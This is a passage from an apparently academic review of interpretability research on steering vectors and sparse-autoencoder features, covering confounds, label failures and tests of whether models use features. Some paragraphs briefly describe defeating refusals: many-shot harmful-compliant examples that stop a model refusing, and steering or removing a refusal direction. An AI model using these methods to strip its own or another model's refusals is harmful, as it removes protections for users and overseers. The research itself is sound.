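The dispute about natural vectors rests on whether a steered model is ever in a state it could reach without steering. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) prove in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* that it almost surely is not. A model has a finite vocabulary and a limited context, so there are only finitely many prompts. Their activations are isolated points in a continuous space, and shifting one of these points by a steering vector has zero probability of landing exactly on another. Even if a vector is chosen to force a match at one token, the activations will almost surely not match at the next.

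They also searched for matching prompts in three models with up to about 1 billion parameters, using vectors for refusal and for an "evil" persona. Their algorithm tries every token in the vocabulary at each position. It recovered the original prompts from ordinary activations, but with steered activations it failed at the first token every time. When they made it continue with the nearest token, it usually returned the original prompt, which produced unsteered behaviour.

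In another test, they put up to 64 examples of harmful requests and compliant answers before a new request. With enough examples, the model stopped refusing, as it did under steering. But as the number of examples grew, its activations moved further from the steered ones. Quite different internal states can evidently produce similar behaviour, so studying a steered state can give the wrong idea of how a prompt produces that behaviour.

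The theorem has limited implications for interpretation because it concerns exact matches. It applies even to a change of one part in a million, which would hardly affect the model's computation. It also implies that removing a feature at its ordinary strength almost always creates a state that no prompt produces, yet such removals are among the best evidence that a model uses a feature. Interpretation depends more on whether the later layers treat the altered state as they would a natural one. Mishra and colleagues leave open how close steered activations come to those of real prompts.

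## Do the chosen features stand for the concept that separates the categories?

Researchers usually name a feature set after the contrast that produced it, so features that fire more on step-by-step solutions than on other text are called "reasoning features". But two groups of texts always differ in other ways too. Step-by-step solutions are also longer and contain more formulas and more sentences that begin with "Let" or "Wait". A feature for any of these properties can score as well in a contrastive selection as a feature for reasoning would. Statisticians call a property that varies along with the intended one a confound.

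A classifier given only surface properties can show how bad the problem is in a given dataset. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) reports such a test on responses at five levels from cold to warm. The classifier was given only the number of words, characters, sentences, punctuation marks and pronouns such as "we" and "you" in each response. It identified the correct level 43.1% of the time, compared with about 20% for guessing. Pronouns may be part of what makes a response warm, but length is clearly a confound, and the warmest version was longer than the coldest in 79.5% of cases.

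### Why sparsity may favour surface cues

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, argue that an SAE's sparsity makes confounding worse. (They are not the Ma and colleagues who measured additivity.) They model the activation on a reasoning text as

h = a·v₁ + b·g

Here v₁ is the direction of a cue that nearly all such texts share, such as the word "wait". The random vector g stands for everything that varies from one piece of reasoning to the next. It has an average squared length of 1 and spreads evenly over k − 1 other directions. The SAE has a perfect dictionary, with one feature for each of the k directions, all at right angles. To get the activations that best balance reconstruction against the sparsity penalty λ, each coordinate is moved towards zero by λ/2, or set to zero if it was already closer than that.

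Suppose a and b are both 1 and λ/2 is 0.2. The cue's activation falls from 1 to 0.8, which preserves 64% of its squared length. The varying part is just as large in total, but it is spread over many directions, so each coordinate is small. With 10 directions, about 32% of its squared length survives on average. With 100, a typical coordinate is 0.1 and about 1% survives, and with 400 almost nothing does. Ma and colleagues prove that the surviving share shrinks exponentially as the number of directions grows, and they derive a similar result for Top-k encoders.

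The argument assumes that reasoning texts have only a cue in common. Since g averages to zero, a direction that the model used whenever it checked a result would not belong to g, and the SAE would keep it as easily as the word "wait". The theorem therefore shows that sparsity discards what varies, but experiments are needed to determine whether the stable part that remains is superficial.

### Injecting tokens into ordinary text

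Ma and colleagues took 1,000 fragments of reasoning, each up to 64 tokens long, and 1,000 fragments of general web text. They ranked features by Cohen's d, the difference in mean activation between the two sets divided by the standard deviation, and kept the top 100. They then inserted three of the tokens that most strongly activated each feature into the web text fragments. If a feature represents reasoning, adding three tokens out of context should hardly change its activation.

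They tried eight ways of inserting the tokens and counted the one that raised the feature most. These are the results for features selected with mathematical reasoning texts:

| Model and layer | Large rise (d ≥ 0.8) | Medium (0.5–0.8) | Small (0.2–0.5) | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, layer 22 | 63% | 9% | 18% | 10% |
| Gemma 3 12B, layer 22 | 23% | 6% | 16% | 55% |
| DeepSeek-R1 version of Llama 8B, layer 19 | 46% | 12% | 19% | 23% |
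| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 16 | 37% | 18% | 28% | 17% |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 21 | 8% | 9% | 29% | 54% |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 13 | 2% | 18% | 36% | 44% |

In the 14 main configurations of model, layer and dataset, 45% to 90% of the features responded to injected tokens. Across all 22 configurations, which add three models and two other ranking formulas, the range is 43% to 96%. These totals include small effects. Large effects occurred in 1% to 66% of features, depending on the configuration, and were rare in the Gemma 2 models.

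The tokens may not fully explain the activation, even when injecting them clearly raises it. In Gemma 3 12B, injection raised the mean activation from 417 to 550, close to the 558 on real reasoning. But the median rose only from 26 to 69, compared with 144 on real reasoning.

### Counterexamples written by a language model

Ma and colleagues then examined up to 20 features per configuration that had not responded to injection. They had Google's Gemini 3 Pro guess what pattern each feature detected and write two kinds of text to test the guess. Texts without reasoning that should still activate the feature counted if its activation reached half its maximum on reasoning texts. Paraphrases of real reasoning that should not activate the feature counted if its activation stayed below 5% of that maximum. Gemini had up to ten rounds to find three of each.

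None of the 248 features from the main configurations or the 126 from the others qualified as a genuine reasoning feature. One feature of Gemma 3 4B fired on passages such as "I need to examine the steps involved", but it also fired strongly on a text about tourists who first need to cross a jungle to reach temple ruins. Another fired on a worked solution in which Jane has 7 stickers and gives away 4, but not on a paraphrase without the first-person planning.

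This is a demanding standard, and some of the counterexamples are debatable. One "non-reasoning" text explains how to pack fragile china step by step, which is a kind of planning. The sticker paraphrase describes the subtraction without carrying it out. Gemini also judged the results of its own search, and a persistent search might find counterexamples to almost any feature. Running the same search on an undisputed feature, such as one for French text, would show how much of the result comes from the method.

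The contrast was also unusually loose, since mathematical solutions and web pages differ far more than the two prompts that He, Xiong and colleagues compared, which ask the same question with and without step-by-step reasoning. The result may therefore not apply to their features, although the Llama feature that made answers begin with "Let" fits the pattern well. The models in this study also only read finished reasoning, and a feature that is active while a model works out its own answer could behave differently.

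Ma and colleagues limit their conclusion to single features. They do not rule out that some features respond to both a cue and some aspect of reasoning, or that reasoning is spread over many features.

### When a cue has real effects

Steering can't show whether a feature represents reasoning. Ma and colleagues raised each of three top-ranked features to twice its maximum in Gemma 3 12B, and accuracy on graduate-level science questions fell from 37.9% to 13.6%, 20.2% and 33.3%. Two of these drops are large, although the paper's abstract calls the changes minimal, and 13.6% is below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The steering probably damaged the answers in general.

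A cue can also improve reasoning. *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (2026) describes a feature for expressions of surprise or realisation in the DeepSeek-R1 version of Llama 8B. Raising this feature's activation improved accuracy, partly because the model more often verified its work, set subgoals and reasoned backwards from the goal. But the feature could help cause reasoning without representing it. As with "Let", the effect may come from the words themselves, since after writing "Oh, wait", a model is likely to check its last step.

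Suppressing features leads to the same ambiguity. In *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026), suppressing the three most active "reasoning" features also removed much of the mathematical typesetting and often every boxed final answer. The researchers infer that the same features carry both reasoning and format. But suppressing one of the features made the vocabulary 37% less varied, and suppressing another made it 42% less varied, so general damage may explain part of the loss.

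### A grid of conditions and strengths

In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen point out that researchers usually check a feature's label by steering with that one feature at one strength. They instead propose a grid with a row for each condition (the single feature, a set of features steered together, and a random direction) and a column for each strength. Each row shows how the effect changes with strength. Comparing rows at equal distortion of the activations shows whether the direction matters or only the size of the change.

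One feature of Qwen3 1.7B fires on disclaimers such as "I don't have personal thoughts or emotions". If steering matched the label, raising the feature should produce at least as many disclaimers as before. In 96 answers per strength to questions about the model's identity, it did the opposite:

| Strength | −1000 | −500 | 0 | +500 | +1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with a disclaimer | 3.1% | 72.9% | 87.5% | 34.4% | 0% |

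At +500, the model often wrote like a contemplative philosopher. But only 12 of these 96 answers were free of recycled phrases, compared with 89 without steering, so much of the change may be the text breaking down. A standard check for repeated words and very short answers flagged none of the 96. Steering studies that rely on such a check may miss a lot of damaged text.

A Gemma 2 2B feature with a similar label gives a clearer result. At a strength of −200, the share of answers with disclaimers fell from 97% to 61%, as expected from the label. But the share written as a collective "we" rose from 6% to 100%, while the text stayed as varied as before. Lowering one feature can amount to raising another, as in the corrigibility example, and this may explain the shift to "we".

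We don't know how often labels fail in this way. The researchers screened 50 Qwen features with 12,000 generated texts and found one possible case, which they rejected after reading the outputs. This doesn't show that such failures are rare, because Qwen's text was already deteriorating at the strengths that changed its style. At least one feature responded much as hoped, with the share of answers containing philosophical vocabulary rising steadily from 0% to 98.6% as the feature was raised from −1000 to +500.

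### Features that predict wrong answers

Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*, tried to remove confounds before steering. They looked for features that predict when Gemma 3 1B and 4B will get a multiple-choice question wrong, using eight datasets on subjects such as science, medicine and common misconceptions. Such a feature can easily respond to the answer letter or the prompt layout, so they presented every question in three formats and four answer orders, and measured how much each feature depended on the correct letter, the format, the order, and the topic or length of the text.

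They excluded a feature if it ranked in the top fifth on any of these four measures. Together with other requirements, such as evidence from at least two datasets, this left 2,205 of 81,304 candidates. From the 300 most predictive, they kept 55 whose decoder directions strongly affected the choice between the right answer and the leading wrong one. The screening only ranks features against each other, so it would exclude some and keep others whether all were clean or all were contaminated. Twenty-six of the final 55 features still had a tag for a formatting or semantic pattern.

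The researchers then steered with one feature at a time on the text of the question or the options. They set it to zero or to its mean, or raised it by one, two or four standard deviations. The margin in this table is the logit of the right letter minus that of the strongest wrong one:

| | Selected features | Random active features |
|---|---|---|
| Interventions | 41,280 | 28,545 |
| Average size of the change in margin | 0.187 | 0.146 |
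| Wrong answers corrected | 35 | 8 |
| Right answers spoiled | 36 | 13 |
| Change grows steadily with strength | 51.8% | 46.6% |

The selected features corrected about 0.19% of the wrong answers, and the random ones corrected 0.06%. That is a real difference, but the selected features also made an equal number of right answers wrong. At the last token of the prompt, steering with the random features changed the margin more than steering with the selected ones.

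The last row of the table covers pairs of a feature and a prompt that the researchers tested at all three upward strengths, including 8,256 pairs for the selected features. It shows how often the size of the change rose steadily with strength, whether or not the change favoured the right answer. If the three sizes came in random order, this would happen in a sixth of the pairs. The actual share was higher, so strength clearly matters. But if strength reliably controlled the size of the change, nearly all the pairs would rise steadily. They did not, and the selected features did little better than random ones.

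Nourbakhsh and colleagues also adapted HalluSAE, a method for detecting a model's false statements that doesn't screen for such confounds. The features it chose changed the margin by 1.76 on average, over ten times as much as the selected features at the same position, but didn't correct significantly more answers. The screening rejected 95.5% of them in every setting where HalluSAE chose them. A large effect on the answer logits is therefore poor evidence that a feature represents the cause of an error. Nourbakhsh and colleagues audited two small models and never steered with several features together.

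### Coffee, coffins and poison

*When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) used public SAEs for all 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B to repeat the experiments of Templeton and colleagues, and reproduced the basic results. A coffee feature in layer 18 activated on coffee-related words in English, German and Japanese, and raising it changed the model's stated favourite drink from a margarita to coffee.

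Other labels were less reliable. A feature in layer 29 labeled "references to coffee" actually responded to the letters "coff". It fired on "coffin", and when the researchers suppressed it in a sentence about a funeral, the model wrote words like "casket" instead. This is the same confounding on a smaller scale, since ordinary text mentions coffee far more often than coffins. A list of typical passages would therefore hardly show whether the feature responds to the drink or the spelling.

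Context also affected whether a feature fired. A feature supposedly for drinks, particularly wine and coffee, fired after "cup of" and "drank", even when the drink was poison, but not on the word "coffee" by itself. For each of five coffee-related features in layer 18, the researchers also chose ten words that fit its label. The matching feature had the strongest response for only two of the five lists. Labels would therefore be of little help in choosing among features when an SAE has split a concept into several.

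Steering worked best in the middle layers. It tended to produce chaotic text in early layers and have little effect in late ones. Small changes in strength could also change the model's answer. A tennis feature changed the model's favourite sport from baseball to soccer at a strength of 1, and to tennis only at 2. A feature for the health effects of coffee made the model choose coffee at 5 but hot tea at 6. Each of these results is a single short output, and a slight disturbance could easily switch a model from one popular sport to another.

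Ronge and colleagues present selected examples and don't estimate how common such failures are. They argue that a few easily found failures are enough for concern about relying on steering for safety. That is reasonable for safety, but we would need a failure rate to judge how far to trust a typical label.

### What better contrasts can fix

Careful design removes some confounds. When a dataset has several answers to the same question, Kaneko and colleagues contrast the answers within each question before averaging, so the subject of the question cancels out. They also use separate data for selecting features, tuning the strength and testing. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) also uses training pairs made of two responses to the same instruction. The model that writes the positive response must convey the concept without using the words that define it. But its instructions also allow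 the response to be partly incoherent, which could introduce a new difference between the two groups of responses.

Grammar allows much tighter control. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* describes 32,000 prompts built from ten sentence templates. Switching the subject between singular and plural changes which verb is correct, but switching another noun does not. The prompts in each comparison have the same number of tokens, with corresponding words in the same positions. A feature for plural nouns in general would respond to both switches, while a feature for the subject's number would respond only to the first. The researchers also select and test features with different templates and words, so a feature tied to one phrase should fail the test. An equally clean pair is hard to imagine for reasoning or warmth, because neither can be added or removed by changing a single word.

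Using more pairs makes the selection more stable. *SteerRM* (2026) looks for features of formatting, such as headers and lists, in models that grade answers. Of the ten features chosen with 500 pairs, only three were also among the ten chosen with 50 pairs, six with 100 and nine with 1,000. More pairs reduce chance differences, but they don't remove a confound present in every pair.

Researchers can also check the features after selecting them. In *Beyond Token Scale* (2026), a language model reads ten passages that strongly activate a feature. The feature passes only if a concept explains at least six of them and no simple rule about wording would also explain them. *Aligned Training* (2026) uses a benchmark based on the classifier of professors and nurses described earlier. The benchmark measures how much of the intended distinction remains after researchers ablate the features for a known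 confound, such as gender.

Generating text is another useful check. When Tan and colleagues had AI agents search for a feature for Portuguese, many of the proposed features separated Portuguese from other text very well. But only a small fraction reliably made the model write Portuguese, and the features that four of the agents submitted didn't make it do so on any of six prompts. This check catches features that do nothing, but not a feature that works by producing a cue such as "Let".

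### Does a set escape the problem?

A set of features could represent something that none of them represents alone, as in the earlier example of New York City. If reasoning is spread over many features in this way, tests of single features will miss it.

A set of features can also separate two groups of texts better than any single feature just because it includes more cues. Suppose each of five features detects a different phrase, and each phrase appears independently in 60% of reasoning texts and 5% of others. The rule "at least two of the five fire" then picks out 91% of reasoning texts and 2% of others. Removing any one phrase would hardly harm this detector, but it would miss any paraphrase that avoids all five.

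Adding more features doesn't remove the confounds either. As the set grows, if its features are weighted by differences in means, it comes close to the ordinary contrastive vector, which contains every average difference between the groups, intended or not.

Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, found a set of features with this problem. They trained an SAE on solutions selected by their reward in reinforcement learning, and a subset of its features sharply separated good solutions from bad ones. An SAE trained without the reward had no features that separated them. But three simple cues also ranked a good solution above a bad one 70% of the time: its length, whether the reasoning section had been closed, and whether there was a boxed answer. Of the good solutions, 99% had a boxed answer, compared with 69% of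 the bad ones. The researchers conclude that the features mostly distinguished complete solutions from incomplete ones.

A set can also mix several unrelated signals. For one contrast between topics, *Steering Without Breaking* (2026) lists three top features with almost equal scores. One promotes football words such as "midfield" and "winger", another promotes "mph" and "maximum", and the last promotes fragments of words. The selection can also depend heavily on the texts. In the Gemma 3 models that Ma and colleagues studied, only 11 to 32 of the top 100 features from mathematical reasoning were also in the top 100 from general reasoning.

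The effect of a set of features may have little to do with any of their labels. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen suppressed three Qwen features together, labeled as philosophy of mind, AI disclaimers and wonder. In 7 of 72 answers, meaningless codes replaced the content, for example in a recipe for tomato soup. The same happened in 6 of 2,400 answers with random directions that distorted the activations equally, and in none of 360 answers with five other sets of three features. The researchers infer that the three features jointly help the model fill a text with meaningful content. Seven answers are weak evidence for such a broad claim, and the other sets often damaged the text in different ways. In one comparison on Llama 3.1 8B, a single feature did about as much harm as a set when the change was equally large.

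Researchers could apply the same tests to a whole set of features by treating the weighted sum of their activations as one score. They would insert the cues of all the features into ordinary text, paraphrase the cues away in real examples, and check whether the score still follows the concept. The country and relation groups of Deng and colleagues passed a related test when they worked in new pairings and a new style of prompt. A group that captured only the wording of the original prompts would probably have failed.

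## Does the model use these features when nobody is steering it?

A feature with an accurate label may still play little part in the model's ordinary computation. To test this, a researcher has to keep the feature within its natural range and see whether the behaviour still depends on it. In *Does the Model Use the Feature?* (October 2026), Tong Che and Yilong Li do this by copying a feature's value from one ordinary prompt into another. They test two published single features, a set of 147 features and two contrastive directions, and the results differ greatly.

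### Four claims and three tests

Che and Li distinguish four claims about a feature, each of which needs its own evidence:

| Claim | Meaning | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Association | The feature fires differently when the behaviour is present | Its activations on new texts |
| Control | Changing the feature changes the behaviour | Steering, with a record of how far it leaves the natural range |
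| Sufficiency | The feature's ordinary values are enough to produce the behaviour | Installation |
| Use | The behaviour depends on the feature's ordinary values | Removal and downstream rescue |

Contrastive selection provides evidence of association, and steering provides evidence of control. The tests for sufficiency and use need pairs of prompts. Let c₁ be a prompt on which the model tends to show the behaviour and c₀ a matched prompt on which it shows it less. The feature's activations on them are z₁ and z₀, and Y(c, z) measures the behaviour on prompt c when the researcher sets the feature to z. The natural difference is

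Δ = mean of [Y(c₁, z₁) − Y(c₀, z₀)]

Installation copies z₁ into c₀, and removal copies z₀ into c₁. Both scores are fractions of the natural difference:

installation = mean of [Y(c₀, z₁) − Y(c₀, z₀)] / Δ

removal = mean of [Y(c₁, z₁) − Y(c₁, z₀)] / Δ

Downstream rescue begins with an edit at an earlier point in the model that changes both the feature and the behaviour on c₁. The researcher then sets the feature back to z₁ while the earlier edit stays in place, and measures how much of the behaviour returns:

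rescue = mean of [Y(restored) − Y(edited)] / mean of [Y(c₁, z₁) − Y(edited)]

A made-up example is a pair of questions, one about the film *12 Angry Men* and one about *20 Angry Men*, which doesn't exist. The behaviour is answering "I don't know", and the feature responds to unfamiliar names.

| Run | Feature | Probability of "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|
| Real film, no edit | 2 | 10% |
| Invented film, no edit | 12 | 80% |
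| Installation: real film, feature set to 12 | 12 | 45% |
| Removal: invented film, feature set to 2 | 2 | 66% |
| Invented film, earlier layer edited | 5 | 40% |
| Rescue: same edit, feature set back to 12 | 12 | 50% |

The natural difference is 70 points. Installation produces 35 of them, so it scores 0.5. Removal takes away 14, so it scores 0.2. The earlier edit removes 40 points and restoring the feature returns 10, so rescue scores 0.25. Che and Li take the installation score (0.5) as the strength of sufficiency, and the larger of the removal and rescue scores (0.25) as the strength of use.

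*Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2025) reports an earlier test of this kind, on whole SAE reconstructions instead of chosen features. The test checked whether GPT-2 small could still do a task when the reconstructions replaced its activations, and whether it failed when only an average activation and the error term remained. This shows whether a dictionary captures what the task needs, but not which of its features matter.

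### Features for familiar and unfamiliar names

The two single features in the audit come from *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024), which investigates how a model recognises that it has no information about something. The researchers had Gemma 2 models complete facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts right, and as unknown if it got all of them wrong. They dropped the names in between.

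They scored every feature by the difference between how often it fired on the last token of known names and of unknown names. They took each feature's lowest score across the four kinds of names, so that a feature specific to films would not rank highest, and excluded features that fired on more than 2% of random tokens. The best known-name feature in Gemma 2 2B fires on "Michael Jordan", and the best unknown-name feature fires on the misspelling "Michael Joordan". As expected, unknown-name features also fired more often on 283 songs released after the models' training data ended.

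Ferrando and colleagues steered the chat version of Gemma 2 2B with the unknown-name feature, at about twice the typical length of the activation vectors. This made the model decline almost all of 100 questions about unknown names, and it could also make the model decline a question about a famous basketball player. Steering with the known-name feature made the model invent facts about a player who doesn't exist. The SAE was trained on the base model, so they infer that chat training repurposed an existing mechanism.

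They also removed the unknown-name direction from every weight matrix that writes to the residual stream. The model then declined far fewer questions, which is better evidence that the model uses the direction than steering provides. Some attention heads in later layers retrieve facts from the name, and they attend more to known names than to unknown ones. Steering with the unknown-name feature reduced this attention, even for known names, and steering with the known-name feature increased it. The unknown-name feature might therefore work by stopping the model from retrieving facts, but this evidence again comes from steering.

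### What the entity features do at ordinary values

Che and Li first confirmed the published association. On 800 held-out names, the known-name feature ranked a known name above an unknown one about 87% of the time, and the unknown-name feature ranked them correctly about 75% of the time. Steering also raised the share of "I don't know" answers on 400 questions about unknown names from 33% to 79%, including answers in which the model says it lacks access to the information or disputes that the thing exists. Counting stock phrases, as Ferrando and colleagues had done, would have given 92% for the same steered answers, so the scoring method accounts for part of the originally reported effect.

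They then set the unknown-name feature to fixed values at the last token of the name, using another 400 questions:

| Value of the feature | "I don't know" answers |
|---|---|
| Unedited | 37.0% |
| 15.5, near the top of its natural range | 38.5% |
| 117.8, the value that published steering reaches | 49.0% |

No unedited activation in this test exceeded 31.7. The 1.5-point rise at the natural value is compatible with no effect, since its 95% interval runs from −1.2 to 4.2 points.

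The extreme value raised the rate by only 12 points here, compared with 46 points for published steering. The published method steers every token from the name to the end of the prompt, so most of its effect seems to depend on tokens after the name, although Ferrando and colleagues selected the feature by its activations on the name.

The known-name feature failed a test with natural changes in wording. The test used 500 pairs of questions about things with a common name and a rare one, such as the game *Battlefield Play4Free*, also called BFP4F. Using the common name raised the accuracy of the answers by 11.2 points. Copying the whole residual stream at the name's last token from the common-name prompt into the rare-name prompt raised accuracy by 10.6 points, but copying only the feature's value changed it by −0.2 points. The information that improved the answers was present at that token,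 but copying this feature's value was not enough to transfer it.

Che and Li tested installation and removal on 148 questions about known names, matched with questions of the same type about unknown names. The model gave "I don't know" answers to 45 of the questions about known names and 86 of those about unknown names, a difference of 41. Installing the unknown-name feature's value in the questions about known names added a net 5 such answers, or 0.12 of the difference. Installing the known-name feature's lower value added 2, or 0.05. Removal scored 0.07 for the unknown-name feature and 0.20 for the known-name feature.

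None of these four effects is clearly different from zero, but the intervals are wide, with upper ends between 0.24 and 0.39. The audit makes it unlikely that either feature accounts for most of the difference at this token, though either could still make a modest contribution. The researchers did not run the rescue test on either feature.

The weak removal results are harder to reconcile with the weight-editing experiment by Ferrando and colleagues, in which the same kind of direction seemed to matter a great deal. The results may differ because the edits cover different amounts of the model. Changing the weights removes the direction at every token and layer, along with any part of other features that overlaps with it.

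Che and Li showed how large this difference can be in a control experiment. They fitted a direction for refusal in response to prompts that ask the model to refuse. At one token in one layer, setting the direction to its average for refusals raised the refusal rate by 29 points, but setting it to its average for answers lowered the rate by only 6 points. Removing the direction at all layers and tokens lowered the rate by 45 points. A weak removal effect at one token is therefore poor evidence that the model ignores a direction. The weak installation results are more informative, because in a similar test, installing the refusal direction at a single token had a clear effect.

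### A set that passes

The agreement features that Marks and colleagues had found did far better. They had found them by estimating the effects of swapping values between singular and plural sentences. Che and Li took 147 of these features in Pythia-70M, from the residual stream after each of its six layers, and treated them as one set. The test sentences published with the features used the same 20 groups of nouns as the training sentences, so Che and Li wrote 232 new sentence pairs with 58 other groups of nouns.

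The researchers measured the behaviour as a margin, the logit of the singular verb minus that of the plural verb. The margin averaged −3.21 after a plural subject and +4.10 after a singular one, a natural difference of 7.32. Installing the singular values after a plural subject raised it to +3.71, a score of 0.95. Removal lowered it to −2.85 after a singular subject, also a score of 0.95. For the rescue test, the researchers edited 60 agreement features in the embeddings, before the first layer. This lowered the margin from +4.10 to +2.89, and restoring the 147 later features raised it to +3.95, a score of 0.88.

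In a related test that used average values instead of matched ones, random sets with the same number of features and similar firing rates changed the margin by only 0.28 to 0.65. The agreement set changed the residual stream about twice as much as the random sets did, which is far too small a gap to explain the difference in their effects on the margin.

The agreement test was easier in some respects. Each prompt had only two tokens before the verb, such as "The nurse", and after every layer the edits covered the second one, so there were few other places where the subject's number could be stored. The last group of features also sits after the final layer, when all that remains is to convert the residual stream into logits. A feature there could pass all three tests just by promoting "is" over "are". Repeating the tests without this group would show how much the earlier features contribute.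 The rescue score was high, but it measures recovery from a fairly small effect, since the edit to the embeddings had removed only 1.21 of the 7.32 logits.

Several differences could explain why the agreement set passed and the entity features did not. The agreement result is for a set of features, while the entity results are for single features. Choosing a verb form is a simple grammatical task, while recognising a gap in one's knowledge may involve many kinds of information. Pythia-70M is also far smaller than Gemma 2 2B. The study does not separate these explanations.

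The selection methods also differed. Marks and colleagues used a method close to installation itself, while Ferrando and colleagues selected features by how often they fired. Running the same tests on single agreement features, and on a set of entity features chosen by their effects, would help distinguish between these explanations.

### Opposite results in Gemma and Llama

Che and Li also tested contrastive directions between known and unknown names in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, to see whether the weakness lay in the SAE features or in the idea of a familiarity signal. They swapped the activations' components along these directions between matched questions, using the same 148 pairs as before for Gemma and 400 pairs for Llama.

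| What the researchers exchanged | Installation | Removal | Rescue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement set, Pythia-70M | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| Unknown-name feature, Gemma 2 2B | 0.12 | 0.07 | not tested |
| Known-name feature, Gemma 2 2B | 0.05 | 0.20 | not tested |
| Contrastive direction, Gemma 2 2B | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.09 |
| Contrastive direction, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.89 | 0.07 | 0.26 |

In Gemma, the contrastive direction had clear effects where the single features did not. So the model has information about familiarity at this token that affects its answers, and each published feature captures only a little of it.

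Installation had a larger effect than removal in Llama, but the reverse was true in Gemma. In Llama, installation raised the number of "I don't know" answers from 120 to 280 out of 400, close to the 299 for unknown names, while removal lowered that 299 only to 287.

A simple model with two features that both signal an unfamiliar name can produce either pattern. If one signal is enough to make the model say "I don't know", installing either feature in a question about a known name produces the behaviour. Removing one from a question about an unknown name has no effect, because the other is still enough. If an earlier edit switches off both, restoring one brings the behaviour back. Installation and rescue therefore score 1, and removal scores 0. If the model needs both signals, the scores are reversed, because installing or restoring one is not enough and removing one prevents the behaviour.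 A feature that the model uses can therefore have a low removal score, which is why Che and Li take the larger of the removal and rescue scores as the strength of use.

Trained models do contain backup components of this kind. GPT-2 small can complete "When Anna and Tom met, Tom gave a book to" with "Anna". The circuit diagram that Makelov and colleagues reproduce shows three attention heads that copy this name to the output, and eight backup heads. Backup components can become active when a researcher ablates the main ones, so the output may change little even though the model normally relies on the ablated part. When researchers suppress features to stop a behaviour, the behaviour can also return while those features remain suppressed.

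Gemma's scores suggest that the model needs several signals together. Llama's high installation and low removal scores suggest that one signal is enough, but if so, restoring the direction should have recovered nearly all of the 50 "I don't know" answers that the earlier edit removed, and it recovered only 13. Backups may explain part of the Llama result, but the earlier edit must also have had effects that restoring the direction could not make up for. Gemma's rescue score is too uncertain to interpret closely because it comes from recovering 2 of 22 answers.

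### Two ways to write the same value

There are several ways to set a feature to a value. For the main agreement test, Che and Li used the decoder update, which is the same as clamping every feature in the set. Running the edited vector through the SAE's encoder again usually gives activations slightly different from those requested, partly because the features' directions overlap. Che and Li therefore also tried the encoder-constrained update, which searches for a change to the residual stream that makes the encoder return almost exactly the requested values.

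The second method was far more accurate by this standard. Its average error for installation did not exceed 0.0000003 on any prompt, compared with up to 0.21 for the decoder update. But it reproduced the behaviour less well. Installation fell from 0.95 to 0.80 and rescue from 0.88 to 0.56, while removal changed little, from 0.95 to 0.98.

A two-dimensional example shows how this can happen. Suppose that changing a subject from plural to singular adds (2, 2) to the residual stream, and that the later layers respond to the sum of the two coordinates, so the natural effect is 4. Suppose also that the encoder reads only the first coordinate, so the feature rises by 2, and that the feature's decoder direction is (0.9, 1). The decoder update then adds (1.8, 2). The encoder reads 1.8 instead of 2, but the effect on the later layers is 3.8, close to the natural 4. The smallest change that makes the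 encoder read exactly 2 is (2, 0), which has an effect of only 2. A change can therefore produce the correct encoder reading but reproduce the natural change poorly, because the later layers respond to the whole residual stream rather than to the encoder's output.

After installation, the preferred verb was the intended one in 229 of 232 pairs with the decoder update and in 230 with the encoder-constrained update. The average error in the logit margin was 0.60 with the decoder update and 1.48 with the encoder-constrained one, a difference that a count of right answers would have missed.

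Che and Li needed another rule for the single entity features. Adding one unit of the unknown-name feature's decoder direction raises the encoder's reading by only about 0.28, so they multiplied the change by about 3.5 to reach the requested value. A plain decoder update would have moved the residual stream less than a third as far. The small installation effect is therefore unlikely to be due to too weak a push.

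### Pathways that are normally dormant

Even an edit that uses natural values and produces the expected answer may not work the way the model normally does. The researchers behind the SAE evaluation above had shown this earlier. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe a tiny network that turns a number x into the vector h = (x, 0, x) and then computes

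y = 2h₂ + h₃

The output always equals the input. The third coordinate carries the signal. The first also follows x, but it has no effect on the output. The second would affect the output but is always zero, so it is dormant.

The direction v = (1, 1, 0)/√2 mixes the useless coordinate with the dormant one. An input of 1 gives h = (1, 0, 1), and an input of 5 gives (5, 0, 5). Copying the amount of v from the second run into the first adds (2, 2, 0), which makes h = (3, 2, 1). The output is then 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as for an input of 5, although the coordinate that normally carries the signal still holds 1. The copied amount of v occurs on a real input, so v would score a perfect 1 on both installation and removal.

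Makelov and colleagues found a similar case inside an MLP of GPT-2 small, on a task where the model completes a sentence with the right name. They trained a direction to change the answer, and copying its value lowered the model's preference for the right name by 47%. Copying all of the MLP's hidden activations, which include that direction, raised the preference by 8%. After they removed the part of the direction that the MLP's output weights map to zero, copying the value along the rest lowered the preference by 13.5%.

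Researchers disagree about whether to call this an illusion. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under this definition. Makelov and colleagues note that rotating the tiny network's axes can make the misleading direction the one that carries the signal. But they argue that attention heads and MLPs do different jobs in a real model, so one shouldn't freely mix their activations in the same way.

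They consider the residual stream less prone to the problem because everything earlier layers write at a token has to pass through it. A direction they trained there kept nearly all its effect when they removed the part that the relevant attention heads ignore. Che and Li edit only the residual stream, partly for this reason, but they add that natural values for individual features can still produce an unnatural state when combined.

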